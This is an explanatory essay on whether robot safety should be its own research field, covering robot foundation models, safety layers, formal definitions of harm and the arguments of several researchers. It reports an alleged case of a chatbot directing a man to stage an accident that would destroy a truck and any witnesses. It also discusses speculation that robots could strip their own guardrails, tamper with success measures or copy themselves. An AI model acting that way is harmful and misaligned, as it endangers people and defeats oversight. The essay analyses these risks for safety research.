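# Robot Safety as a Separate Line of Research

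## What robot safety means and what "separate" could mean

Robot safety is the study and practice of keeping robots from harming people. For most of its history it was a branch of machinery engineering. Companies have recently begun connecting robots to large AI models that accept instructions in ordinary language, and researchers disagree about who should make these robots safe. Some think machinery engineering can still do it, and others would leave it to the people who build the models. A third group believes that preventing harm from robots has become a separate research problem and needs its own field. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different robots in mind.

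### From the fenced arm to the generalist

Most industrial robots are in factories, which had about 5 million of them at the end of 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). A typical one is an arm that repeats a programmed movement inside a fence, welding or lifting the same part all day. Safety depends mostly on the fence, which is meant to keep people out of reach while the arm moves. If someone opens the gate, a switch stops the arm, so the arm's software needs no information about people.

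A collaborative robot works without a fence, beside people who may hand it parts or guide its arm. Its designers have to expect contact, so they limit the arm's speed and force and make it yield when it meets resistance. The job is still narrow, so an engineer can write down beforehand what the arm will do and what it might hit.

No one can write that list for a generalist robot, which takes instructions in ordinary language and is meant to do many tasks in many places. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that cooks, cleans and makes repairs. Such a robot will encounter objects and requests that its makers never considered.

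Few generalist robots are at work yet. Humanoid sales give a rough idea of the numbers, although a generalist robot need not look like a person. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to research institutions or companies gathering training data, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a Federation press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, says that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a remote human operator. Investors expect this to change. In *The case for physical AI safety*, Häon and Stocking (2026) count at least $10.8 billion raised by startups making general-purpose humanoids, and another $7.9 billion by startups making AI models to run robots. With so few in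 use, arguments about generalist robots rest mostly on laboratory tests and forecasts, whereas arguments about factory arms can draw on decades of use.

Physical AI and embodied AI are wider terms that both mean AI that senses and acts on the physical world directly, including drones and self-driving cars as well as robots. Neither term covers a robot arm that replays a fixed program, because the arm has learned nothing.

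### How an instruction becomes a movement

A robot's policy is the part of its software that chooses its next action from what it senses. For decades, roboticists made a new policy for each job, such as stitching wounds or climbing stairs. A robot foundation model replaces many of these policies with one large model, which developers train on broad data and adapt to control robots across many tasks. The most relevant kind here is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

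*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence. It builds on an existing model of about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned to relate pictures to text. This larger model receives images from several cameras, the current position of the robot's joints, and the instruction. An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" is too coarse to act on, so a higher-level policy or a person supplies the next step, such as "open the fridge door". A smaller network, the action expert, then takes the larger model's internal activity as input and produces an action chunk, a short run of commands for the joints or the gripper. The robot carries out the whole chunk or only its first part, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

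The action expert generates movements by starting from random numbers and refining them over several passes until they form a usable motion. *ActionCache* (2026) identifies this technique in many recent VLAs. The earlier RT-2 model instead represented actions as text tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes, according to *NF-VLA* (2026). Some developers reassign the least-used tokens in a model's vocabulary to represent movements.

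Google DeepMind also places a planner above its VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid given the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

Training matters for safety because it fixes what the policy aims at. Much of the data consists of recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The developers adjust the model to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over those recordings:

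log π(a | o, c)

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to an action chunk *a*, given recent observations *o* and the instruction and other context *c*. Training makes the recorded movements more probable. No term in the expression represents harm, so any caution the robot shows has to come from the choice of recordings, from labels (Ai and colleagues mark mistakes and score the quality of each recording), from general knowledge left over from the original vision-language model, or from some device outside the policy. Most of the effort behind these models has gone into capability research, which is work that makes a robot able to do more tasks or to do them better.

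### Functional, physical and behavioural safety

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, divides the history of robot safety into three layers, each arriving with a new kind of machine.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline, used for industrial robots, that makes protective functions work reliably when parts fail. For example, an emergency stop must still stop the arm after a wire breaks. Engineers list the ways hardware and software can go wrong, decide how reliable each protective function has to be, and add backup channels where one is not enough.

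In the survey's scheme, physical safety became a concern with the arrival of collaborative robots. A robot arm that is working correctly can still hurt the person beside it by pressing too hard. Researchers measured how much force, pressure and energy the human body can take, and designers built controllers to keep contact below those limits.

The newest layer is behavioural safety, which concerns harm from a robot's own decisions in a world it only partly perceives. Self-driving cars raised the problem first. *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* (Știrile ProTV, 2026) describes tests in which researchers at Robocurve placed a doll representing a baby next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that was not the bread. Robots in these tests exceeded the accepted level of risk 27% of the time, and 88% of the time when the researchers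 blurred the camera images. This could have happened even with every motor and sensor working properly. Methods for this layer include monitoring the robot while it runs and writing a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feng and colleagues call this layer the least codified of the three, whereas international standards have long covered the other two.

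The earlier layers remained as later ones were added, and one layer can't easily replace another. A household robot with excellent judgment would still need a stop button that works when a relay sticks, and an arm that gives way when a child runs into it. Google DeepMind's models can detect a person entering the robot's working area and halt, but the company warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Learned stopping is useful, but it doesn't replace a stop that meets functional safety requirements.

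Some writers on physical AI think the older layers now get too much attention. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, argues that current work guards against bumps, which the post considers a solved problem, and leaves the model's decisions unguarded. Calling bumps solved is fair for a fenced arm but doubtful for a generalist robot. Google reported when it released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 that a new way of steering around hazards had raised safe task completion near people by 43% in its own evaluations, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* (2026). That gain would have been impossible if robots already moved safely around people nearly every time.

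### The arm and the peanuts

Sinha and colleagues draw a related distinction between physical and semantic safety, which recurs throughout the debate. They use "physical safety" more broadly than the survey does, to mean keeping the robot and its surroundings out of dangerous physical states, including collisions, falls and excessive force. For example, a kitchen robot turning from the sink might hit the person next to it with its arm. An engineer can describe that danger with positions, speeds and forces, define the states to avoid, and use mathematics developed over decades to keep the robot out of them. One such tool is a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would take the robot outside a defined safe set.

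Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they mean. For example, the same kitchen robot might hand a bowl of peanuts to an allergic guest. The positions and forces are the same as when it hands the bowl to anyone else, so no safe set defined by positions and forces can exclude one handover without excluding the other. The robot's software needs to represent that the bowl holds peanuts, that guests eat what they are given, and that this guest must not eat peanuts. An engineer could add a rule about peanuts, but Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list every such rule a home requires.

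They also concede that the boundary is blurred, since an allergic reaction is as physical as a bruise. In their account, hazards differ in how much the safety judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A blow injures at once, while a blanket left on a heater may take an hour to catch fire. They leave open whether one set of methods could cover the whole range. Semantic safety falls within what Feng and colleagues call behavioural safety, which also includes robots that someone has tricked into dangerous acts.

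### Three meanings of "separate"

Whether robot safety should be separate sounds like a single question, but people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

"Separate" can mean that robot safety is a distinct problem, with concepts and methods that nobody would obtain just by solving related problems. Feng and colleagues argue that the safety of embodied AI cannot be reduced to traditional robot safety plus the safety of language-model agents, partly because physical actions are often irreversible and partly because an instruction can be harmless as text but dangerous as a movement. This argument separates robot safety from two other kinds of safety research but leaves open whether it is separate from capability research. That seems to depend on the hazard. Better capability would fix a robot that drops knives because it is clumsy. But a better grip would not remove the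 hazard in the peanut example, because the robot would still deliver the peanuts. Häon and Stocking make a similar distinction. They set aside ordinary task failures, which companies must fix to sell their products, and worry about models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use.

"Separate" can also describe a part of the machine that an engineer could point to on a diagram, such as an emergency stop or a safety filter. The alternative is to train the policy itself to act safely, without an identifiable safety component. Existing robots mix the two. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about the meaning of its actions and calls on low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

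Finally, "separate" can mean separate work, with its own people, money and institutions. Häon and Stocking are founding a Physical AI Safety Institute, which will use a research fellowship, workshops and an open course to draw researchers into the area. Google DeepMind also has a robot safety team, led by Vikas Sindhwani, but it sits inside the company that builds the models. Worries about capability externalities, the unintended advances in capability that safety research brings about, also concern this kind of separation. For instance, a method that detects when a robot is about to fail may also help it finish more tasks.

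Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, as Sinha and colleagues do. They accept that there is a separate problem, since they call for a new era of "embodied AI safety" that covers a wider set of hazards than robotics has dealt with before. They are lukewarm about a separate part, and treat guardrails that act while the robot runs as a last layer on top of a model that its designers have already made safer. They reject developing capabilities first and handling safety apart from them, because they want safety to shape every stage from data collection to hardware. A manufacturer can also have a separate part without separate work, for example if its ordinary engineers design the emergency stop.

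The debate includes four views. The first is that preventing harm is partly a philosophical problem, because an engineer cannot build a robot to avoid harm without some answer to what harm is and who decides. Häon and Stocking, joined by Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hold the second view, that robot safety needs a dedicated field. Sinha and colleagues hold the third, that safety belongs inside capability work, where the decisions that shape a robot are made. The fourth is that product standards and law, which already govern other dangerous machines, are enough for robots too.

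## Why preventing harm is partly a philosophical problem

A programmer who wants a robot to avoid harming people has to define harm in terms a computer can check. Weld and Etzioni (1994) took up this task in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, using Isaac Asimov's science-fiction rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. They warned that society would reject autonomous machines unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

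"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" raises four questions: how to formalise "harm", how an agent (a program or machine that acts on its own) can avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation, what it should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. The second is an engineering question, but the other three depend partly on what people value and what they owe one another.

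### A planner that protects files

Weld and Etzioni worked in classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. They assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects.

One option was to give the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world by how good it is. This option was rejected because the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Instead, a person lists conditions to protect, and the planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal without violating them.

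The stricter kind of protection is called dont-disturb. Let W₀ be the starting state and Wⱼ the state after step j of the plan. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when the following is true for every step j and every instance of the condition C:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

The agent may not take any step that makes a protected condition false if it was true at the start. It does not have to repair conditions that were already false. For example, if a constraint protects the privacy of someone's files and one file is already public, the agent may leave it public. Such constraints cannot contradict each other, because an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

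The weaker kind, restore, lets the agent break a condition for a while. If Wₙ is the state at the end of the plan and G is the goal, the requirement is:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, unless G requires C to be false

An agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni ranked this kind of cleanup requirement below the user's orders, and dont-disturb constraints above them. The agent therefore refuses an order it can carry out only by violating a dont-disturb constraint, but it will leave a mess if an order requires it.

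Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it can respond in four ways. It can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start, since the action then changes nothing. If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner can confront it by making sure those circumstances are absent when it acts. For instance, a robot that would spill a full jug by tilting it could empty the jug first. The planner can also evade the violation by arranging for the constraint to hold in some other way. If none of these works, it must refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

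In their main example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. A dont-disturb constraint requires every file to be either on a backup tape or still on the disk. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. It can't disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront it, because deleting a file removes it in all circumstances. To preserve the user's document, the planner must either evade the violation by copying the file to tape first or refuse to delete it.

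This example doesn't involve a robot. Weld and Etzioni remarked in a footnote that roboticists by then worked mostly on movement and control, so "The First Law of Agenthood" might have been a better title, but they kept "Robotics" as a tribute to Asimov. The footnote is some evidence against treating the definition of harm as a problem only for robots, since a program that only manages files raises it too. Having a body does change which solutions work. Evasion succeeds in this example because a copy of a file is as good as the original, but a person's hand can't be copied before a robot moves near it. Restore constraints have a similar weakness. Weld and Etzioni expected tidying up to be easy in software and kitchens because most actions there are reversible, but a burn can't be undone.

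### What the constraints leave open

Someone still has to choose the conditions to protect. A household robot would need a very long list, as the peanut example suggested, and every item on it would be equally absolute. If the list included not scratching the table, the robot could not scratch it even to reach a choking child. Weld and Etzioni recognised that they had no efficient way to handle trade-offs. They also pointed out that some orders use things up, so a rule against waste has to allow a robot to break some number of eggs when it makes an omelette.

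Dont-disturb also covers only half of Asimov's law, because it restricts what the agent does but not what it allows to happen. Weld and Etzioni sketched a "vigilant" agent to cover the other half. Each constraint would name the people it applied to, so a constraint on "everyone" would have the agent try to prevent violations by anybody. But they noted that the agent would not know what other people were trying to do, so it might tidy a workbench while someone was still using it. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. In a complicated world, it might even turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

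A vigilant agent that worked perfectly could still be wrong to intervene. An essay in The Conversation describes a care robot whose elderly owner wants to take a steep walk. Falling is a common risk after 65, and a person can reasonably prefer that risk to being watched constantly. A robot that obeyed Asimov's law would have to interfere. The essay argues that the robot should let a competent adult go if only minor injury is likely, but someone must then decide who is competent and which injuries are minor.

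Medicine raises the same conflict. *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015) describes how the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small robot called Nao to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, letting her skip the dose might harm her, while insisting would override her autonomy. The Andersons gave a learning program cases that bioethicists had already resolved, and the program extracted patterns to guide the robot in new cases. The programmer doesn't have to write a rule, but the method still relies on the bioethicists' moral judgment. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches AI and ethics at Stanford, objects that nobody can tell why such a program arrives at a particular rule.

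### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers have tried for decades to define harm, but they agree so little that one of them, Bradley, called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Under the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A surgeon's cut is therefore harmless if the patient would have been worse off without the operation.

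Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that software can use. Suppose that an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. For outcomes that one can list, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *ā* is a default action used for comparison, such as giving no treatment. The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, so cases where the action left someone better off cannot cancel out cases where it left someone worse off.

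Their example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, and taking no treatment as the default, the formula gives these results:

| Treatment | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
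|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The harm of 0.1 comes from patients whom Treatment 2 kills and who would have recovered without it (half of the 20%). Treatment 1 has no such victims. A program that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment, whereas doctors consistently favour the first. Richens and colleagues reproduce the doctors' preference by subtracting a penalty from the utility:

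V = U − λh

The number λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. When λ is 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The method requires a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes. Survival statistics are not enough, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The method also requires a default action for comparison, and the result can depend on which default is chosen. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when measuring the harm done by a drug, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor.

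Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that a default action is the wrong comparison. They imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines by prescribing a medicine that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the formula calculates zero harm, even though the medicine clearly hurt the patient.

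They compare the outcome with a default utility *d* instead, which is a level of well-being that the person can expect. In their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the outcome is worse for the person than *d*.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if it also meets a third condition:

- H3: the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

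H2 relies on a refined notion of cause. Beckers and colleagues use an example from Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so if we simply compare what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack, the heart attack did him no harm. The refined notion allows some facts to stay fixed while others change. If we keep fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

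Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that avoids a stationary vehicle by steering into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5, and hitting the vehicle 0. If Bob can expect to be unhurt, the car harmed him, but it didn't strictly harm him, because staying on course would have been worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the vehicle. If the model includes an alert as an option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. In their analysis, the dispute is about which options the manufacturer gave the car, and they do not try to settle it.

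The choice of *d* is also open to dispute. According to Beckers and colleagues, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but the same act does no harm in a European country where nobody expects one. They offer no general method for choosing *d* and regard this flexibility as a merit. It probably helps a court that hears arguments after an accident, but an engineer has to choose a value before the robot leaves the factory.

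How much harm to tolerate is another such choice. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers software that helps human experts make predictions. The user picks a bound α between 0 and 1, and the method searches for settings that keep the average harm below it. A robot that moves among people needs such a bound, because the only way to guarantee that it never bumps into anyone is to keep it still. Mathematics can help an engineer stay under the bound, but a person has to choose it.

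### Chest compressions

Chest compressions can keep a person alive after the heart has stopped, but they often break ribs. Using the same force on someone who is asleep would be assault. A safety filter based only on force would have to permit both or forbid both.

The counterfactual formula separates the two cases. Suppose that being unhurt is worth 1, being alive with broken ribs 0.9, and being dead 0, that compressions are certain to save the patient, and that the default action is to stand by. The patient would otherwise have died, so the harm is max{0, 0 − 0.9} = 0. The sleeper would otherwise have been unhurt, so the harm is max{0, 1 − 0.9} = 0.1. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the answer for the patient depends on the default utility. If it is that of an unhurt person, the compressions harmed the patient without strictly harming them, just as the car harmed Bob. If it is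 what someone whose heart has stopped can expect, the compressions did no harm.

Part of the difficulty is perception. A robot that could detect a pulse would have most of the information it needed to tell the patient from the sleeper, and a causal model would let it predict what would happen if it did nothing. But suppose the patient has signed an order refusing resuscitation. The pulse, the force and the prediction are the same as before, yet many people would say the robot must not touch the patient.

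A programmer could try to account for this by giving survival a lower score for patients who have refused treatment. That score would be wrong for a patient who refused on religious grounds but would be glad, on balance, to be alive. The utility U can also depend on the action itself, so the programmer could subtract something for treating a person without consent. How much to subtract is a moral judgment that the programmer has to make before the formula is useful.

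The formula also doesn't specify the default action, which determines whether inaction counts as harm. If the default is to stand by, a robot that watches the patient die has taken the default action and caused zero harm, but if the default is what a trained rescuer would do, the same robot has caused a harm of 0.9. Choosing between these defaults means deciding whether a household robot has a duty to rescue people, which Asimov's law was supposed to settle.

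### A robot that rescues

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a real robot a duty to prevent harm. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had information about the hole. Robot H, which stood in for a human, drove around avoiding obstacles but could not detect the hole.

Twice a second, a simulator tested about 30 possible next moves for robot A and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. The researchers illustrate the scoring with a danger scale on which 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. If every move leaves the human equally safe, robot A picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the move with the least danger for the human. In their example, standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human,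 while cutting across the human's path scores 4 for each, so the robot cuts across despite the risk to itself.

Robot A avoided the hole every time when it was alone. When robot H, a stand-in for a human, headed for the hole, robot A intercepted it in every run, and H's own obstacle avoidance turned it aside. The researchers then sent two stand-in humans towards the hole at once in 33 runs. Robot A saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs, including the 9% in which it saved both, and saved neither in the rest. In one of the failed runs, its software rated the two dangers as equal, and it tried to reach both and was too late for either. Many of the successes were luck, because small differences in when and where the robots started sometimes led the software to detect one danger before the other.

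Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, but they chose not to because they thought ethics, rather than engineering, should determine it. Deng illustrates the problem with a choice between a child and an adult.

The experiment is a proof of principle under favorable conditions. An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, the simulation ran on a laptop, and the software assumed that H would continue in a straight line. H also had no wishes that a rescue could override. The researchers made several moral choices before the first run, such as ranking a collision as less bad than a fall and the human as more important than the robot. In a post on the robotics website Robohub, Winfield explains that the designer of such a system decides what "bad" means, and that it could mean unsafe, unethical, or forbidden by a product standard.

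The basic design, in which a robot chooses moves by simulating their results, follows a form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. Winfield acknowledges in another Robohub post that it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties or virtues, so the choice of ethical theory was partly practical.

### Replacing rules with empowerment

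Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, tried to avoid defining "harm" because they thought such words were too ambiguous for a robot to apply, given that even lawyers argue over them. In their proposal, the robot tries to preserve people's empowerment, a measure of their ability to affect the world around them. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with top-down philosophical definitions of how machines should behave.

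For a single time step, the empowerment of an agent in state *r* is:

E(r) = max I(S_{t+1}; A_t | r)

A_t is the action the agent takes now, and S_{t+1} is what it senses one step later. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much the action affects the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about. For example, a person who can reach eight different places has 3 bits. If a robot parks in the doorway and leaves only four within reach, she has 2 bits. If she is tied to a chair or dead, she has 0 bits.

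Salge and Polani define three versions of empowerment, which correspond roughly to Asimov's Three Laws. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment tends to protect people and keep out of their way. Maximising the influence that the human's actions have on what the robot senses keeps the robot within reach and makes it respond reliably, which is a rough substitute for obedience. Maximising its own empowerment gives the robot a reason to avoid damage to itself.

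In one of their simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because its body makes a gap for the person to pass through. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore move there without any rule about lasers. In Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, one of the researchers says such a robot would normally avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would also have a reason not to lock people up for their own safety, since confinement leaves them with fewer options.

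Salge and Polani acknowledge several difficulties. The computation grows steeply with the number of actions, the number of sensor readings and the time horizon, and their own simulations are small. The robot has to recognise people and needs a model of what they can do and perceive. A short horizon misses slow harms, just as a polluter's freedom looks harmless until the damage builds up. Combining the three versions requires choosing how much weight to give each. In a game simulation they discuss, a computer-controlled companion saved itself while the player took minor damage, then rescued the player. This reverses Asimov's order of priority, but they defend it because the player still had a companion afterwards.

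The designer also has to decide which of a person's senses to include in the model. If the model covers only the person's position, the robot will protect only their ability to move around, and it could hurt them badly without registering any loss as long as they could still walk away. The patient who refused resuscitation is a harder case. A dead person has no empowerment, so a robot that maximised empowerment would resuscitate the patient, breaking their ribs, despite the signed refusal. Salge and Polani do not claim to give a complete account of ethical behaviour. Their method replaces the definition of harm with the assumption that it is better for people to have more options, which is usually true but is still a view about what is good for people.

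### The case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, thinks that much of the work on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions, is a mistake. Yampolskiy complains that most papers in the area are purely philosophical and debate whether machines should have Kantian, utilitarian or other convictions. Ethical norms differ between people, so no code could satisfy humanity as a whole, and the debate has no natural end.

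Even a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as people do, and nobody should accept that from a machine they have designed. Yampolskiy wants machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" and don't debate right and wrong. The paper quotes at length the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that people and robots can live together under a shared law without sharing values. It also says that a machine should never be in a position to end a human life or make any other non-trivial moral judgment about people. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yampolskiy describes the aim of machine ethics as building an "artificial ethicist" and says he is particularly concerned about life-and-death decisions.

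The proposed alternative is a science of AI safety engineering, with its own journals and conferences and experiments by practising computer scientists. One line of work would confine a powerful AI system to sealed hardware and ask it only questions that people could have answered without its help. The main challenge would be to develop systems that can improve themselves and prove, after each improvement, that they are still safe. Review boards would examine research proposals and could restrict work that might lead to an uncontrolled general intelligence. The title describes machine ethics as "a wrong approach", but the proposal in the text is milder, with scientific work supplementing the philosophy.

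Much of this is persuasive. Weld and Etzioni's planner protects files without any capacity for moral reasoning, and a robot doesn't need that capacity to stop when someone opens a gate. Disagreement among philosophers is also a poor reason to delay work on better brakes.

An engineer who follows Yampolskiy's advice must still choose what counts as harm. A proof of safety shows only that a system meets a specification, which a person has to write. If the specification for a care robot leaves out distress, the robot can be proven safe and still terrify its owner. Differing norms are a problem for safety too, because people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about what is safe enough. Confinement is also of little use for a robot whose job is to move around someone's home.

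Asking robots to obey the law leaves part of the decision about harm to legislators, who have not finished making it. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposed AI Act, and stakeholders wanted a definition, according to the accompanying documents. Legislators may be the right people to decide, and so may the committees that set pain thresholds for contact with robots or the companies that write constitutions for them, but all of them would be answering Weld and Etzioni's first question, which is what counts as harm.

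Yampolskiy's argument does show that the robot need not make the moral choices itself. People can make them beforehand and give engineers a specification to meet. This works well for a factory arm, but a generalist robot will face cases that nobody has decided. Its designers can have it stop and call a person in those cases, which is often sensible and respects Yampolskiy's ban on moral judgments by machines. But this would be a bad policy for a robot alone with someone whose heart has stopped, and designers who adopt it have decided that the robot should let that person die.

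## The case for a dedicated field of robot safety research

Once people have decided which harms a robot must avoid, researchers still have to find ways to build robots that avoid them. Häon and Stocking think far too few researchers are trying. Their white paper, *The case for physical AI safety*, applies a test used to compare causes in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Under this test, a problem deserves more effort if it is important, neglected, and tractable (meaning that extra work would bring progress).

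Häon and Stocking wrote the paper to launch their institute. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who agree with them, wrote their post to launch a research lab, Convergent Robotics. People who start organisations tend to think their subject is neglected, so the claim that robot safety is neglected needs particular checking.

### Acting without human help

An AI system without a body usually needs a person to carry out physical harm. Häon and Stocking cite a lawsuit in which Google's chatbot Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck, its records and any witnesses. The man gave up waiting for the truck and went home. If the chatbot had controlled a sufficiently dexterous robot, it would not have needed him. Häon and Stocking know of no evidence that language models pursue such goals unprompted, and they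 note that the alleged instructions came out of a long conversation, but a household robot would also spend a long time with the same people.

Häon and Stocking concede that, for now, an AI system would find it easier to persuade a person to do a job than to do it with a robot. They expect this to change because investors are funding the work that would change it. Startups have raised $7.9 billion for robot foundation models, including up to $2 billion for Skild AI and $1.07 billion for Physical Intelligence, and $10.8 billion for humanoids, including $1.9 billion for Figure AI. These sums reflect investors' hopes, which may be wrong, but Häon and Stocking ask only that people take seriously the chance that the investors are right.

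Häon and Stocking also assume that robots will become good with their hands before disembodied AI can advance robotics research on its own. If they don't, it might be better to concentrate on making disembodied AI safe and then leave robot safety to it.

Robots also pose risks that have little to do with strength or dexterity. Chatbot makers keep their best models on their own servers, where users can't tamper with them. A robot can't wait for a slow network, so its maker has a strong reason to put the model on board, and an owner or thief could then remove its guardrails. People may trust a machine with an expressive body more than they trust a chatbot, and its cameras and microphones record the home it works in. Häon and Stocking think technical research could help with malicious use, misaligned goals, accidents, emotional dependence and loss of privacy. They also worry about inequality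 and about whoever controls large numbers of robots, but expect those problems to need governance research.

### The harms that companies will leave

Häon and Stocking limit their case to harm in situations that nobody tested, and set aside ordinary task failures. Published success rates for robot foundation models are around 80% to 90% in controlled tests, and real homes are probably harder, so Häon and Stocking estimate that these robots would fail at least 20% of the time if companies deployed them now. Nobody would keep such a robot at home, so companies have to fix these failures whether or not a separate field exists.

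Market pressure might miss dangerous mistakes that are rare. Suppose a robot makes such a mistake once in a million tasks. A company that tests it on 1,000 tasks will almost certainly see nothing wrong, and neither will nearly any buyer. But 10,000 of these robots, each doing 20 tasks a day, would complete a million tasks every five days and make one such mistake in that time, on average.

Häon and Stocking give other reasons to doubt that companies will fill the gap. Chatbot companies have failed to prevent many real harms, and delivery robots, which have a much simpler job than household robots, have already shattered two Chicago bus shelters. A software update can change a robot after it is sold, and it is often unclear who is liable when a robot hurts someone. Still, they think companies would gladly adopt safety methods that were cheap enough, and that research could make them cheaper.

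Alt and colleagues point to British factories of the 1830s, where machines cut off many workers' fingers and hands before regulation addressed the danger. This example fits warehouses better than homes. The workers had not chosen the machines, whereas a family that buys a household robot is choosing a risk to itself and has more reason to ask about safety. The family's guests and neighbours, like the factory workers, did not choose the machine.

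### Actions that nobody can undo

According to Alt and colleagues, the most dangerous property of physical AI is that its actions are often irreversible. The harm may come well after the action, as when a robot hands a toddler a knife or an automated laboratory accidentally makes and releases a toxic compound.

Alt and colleagues also worry that a robot, unlike a chatbot, could alter its own hardware. A robot with good hands could in principle remove a physical guardrail or tamper with whatever measures its success, which would make safety devices mounted on the robot harder to rely on. In the extreme case, robots would build other robots, including copies of themselves. Alt and colleagues present these possibilities as their current intuitions rather than as findings.

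Their point about fleets does not depend on such speculation. A company can withdraw a chatbot by changing what runs on its servers. Shutting down or reconfiguring robots may require someone to visit warehouses, hospitals and people's homes, which would limit how fast a fix can spread. A permanent network connection would let the company act remotely, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise serious privacy concerns.

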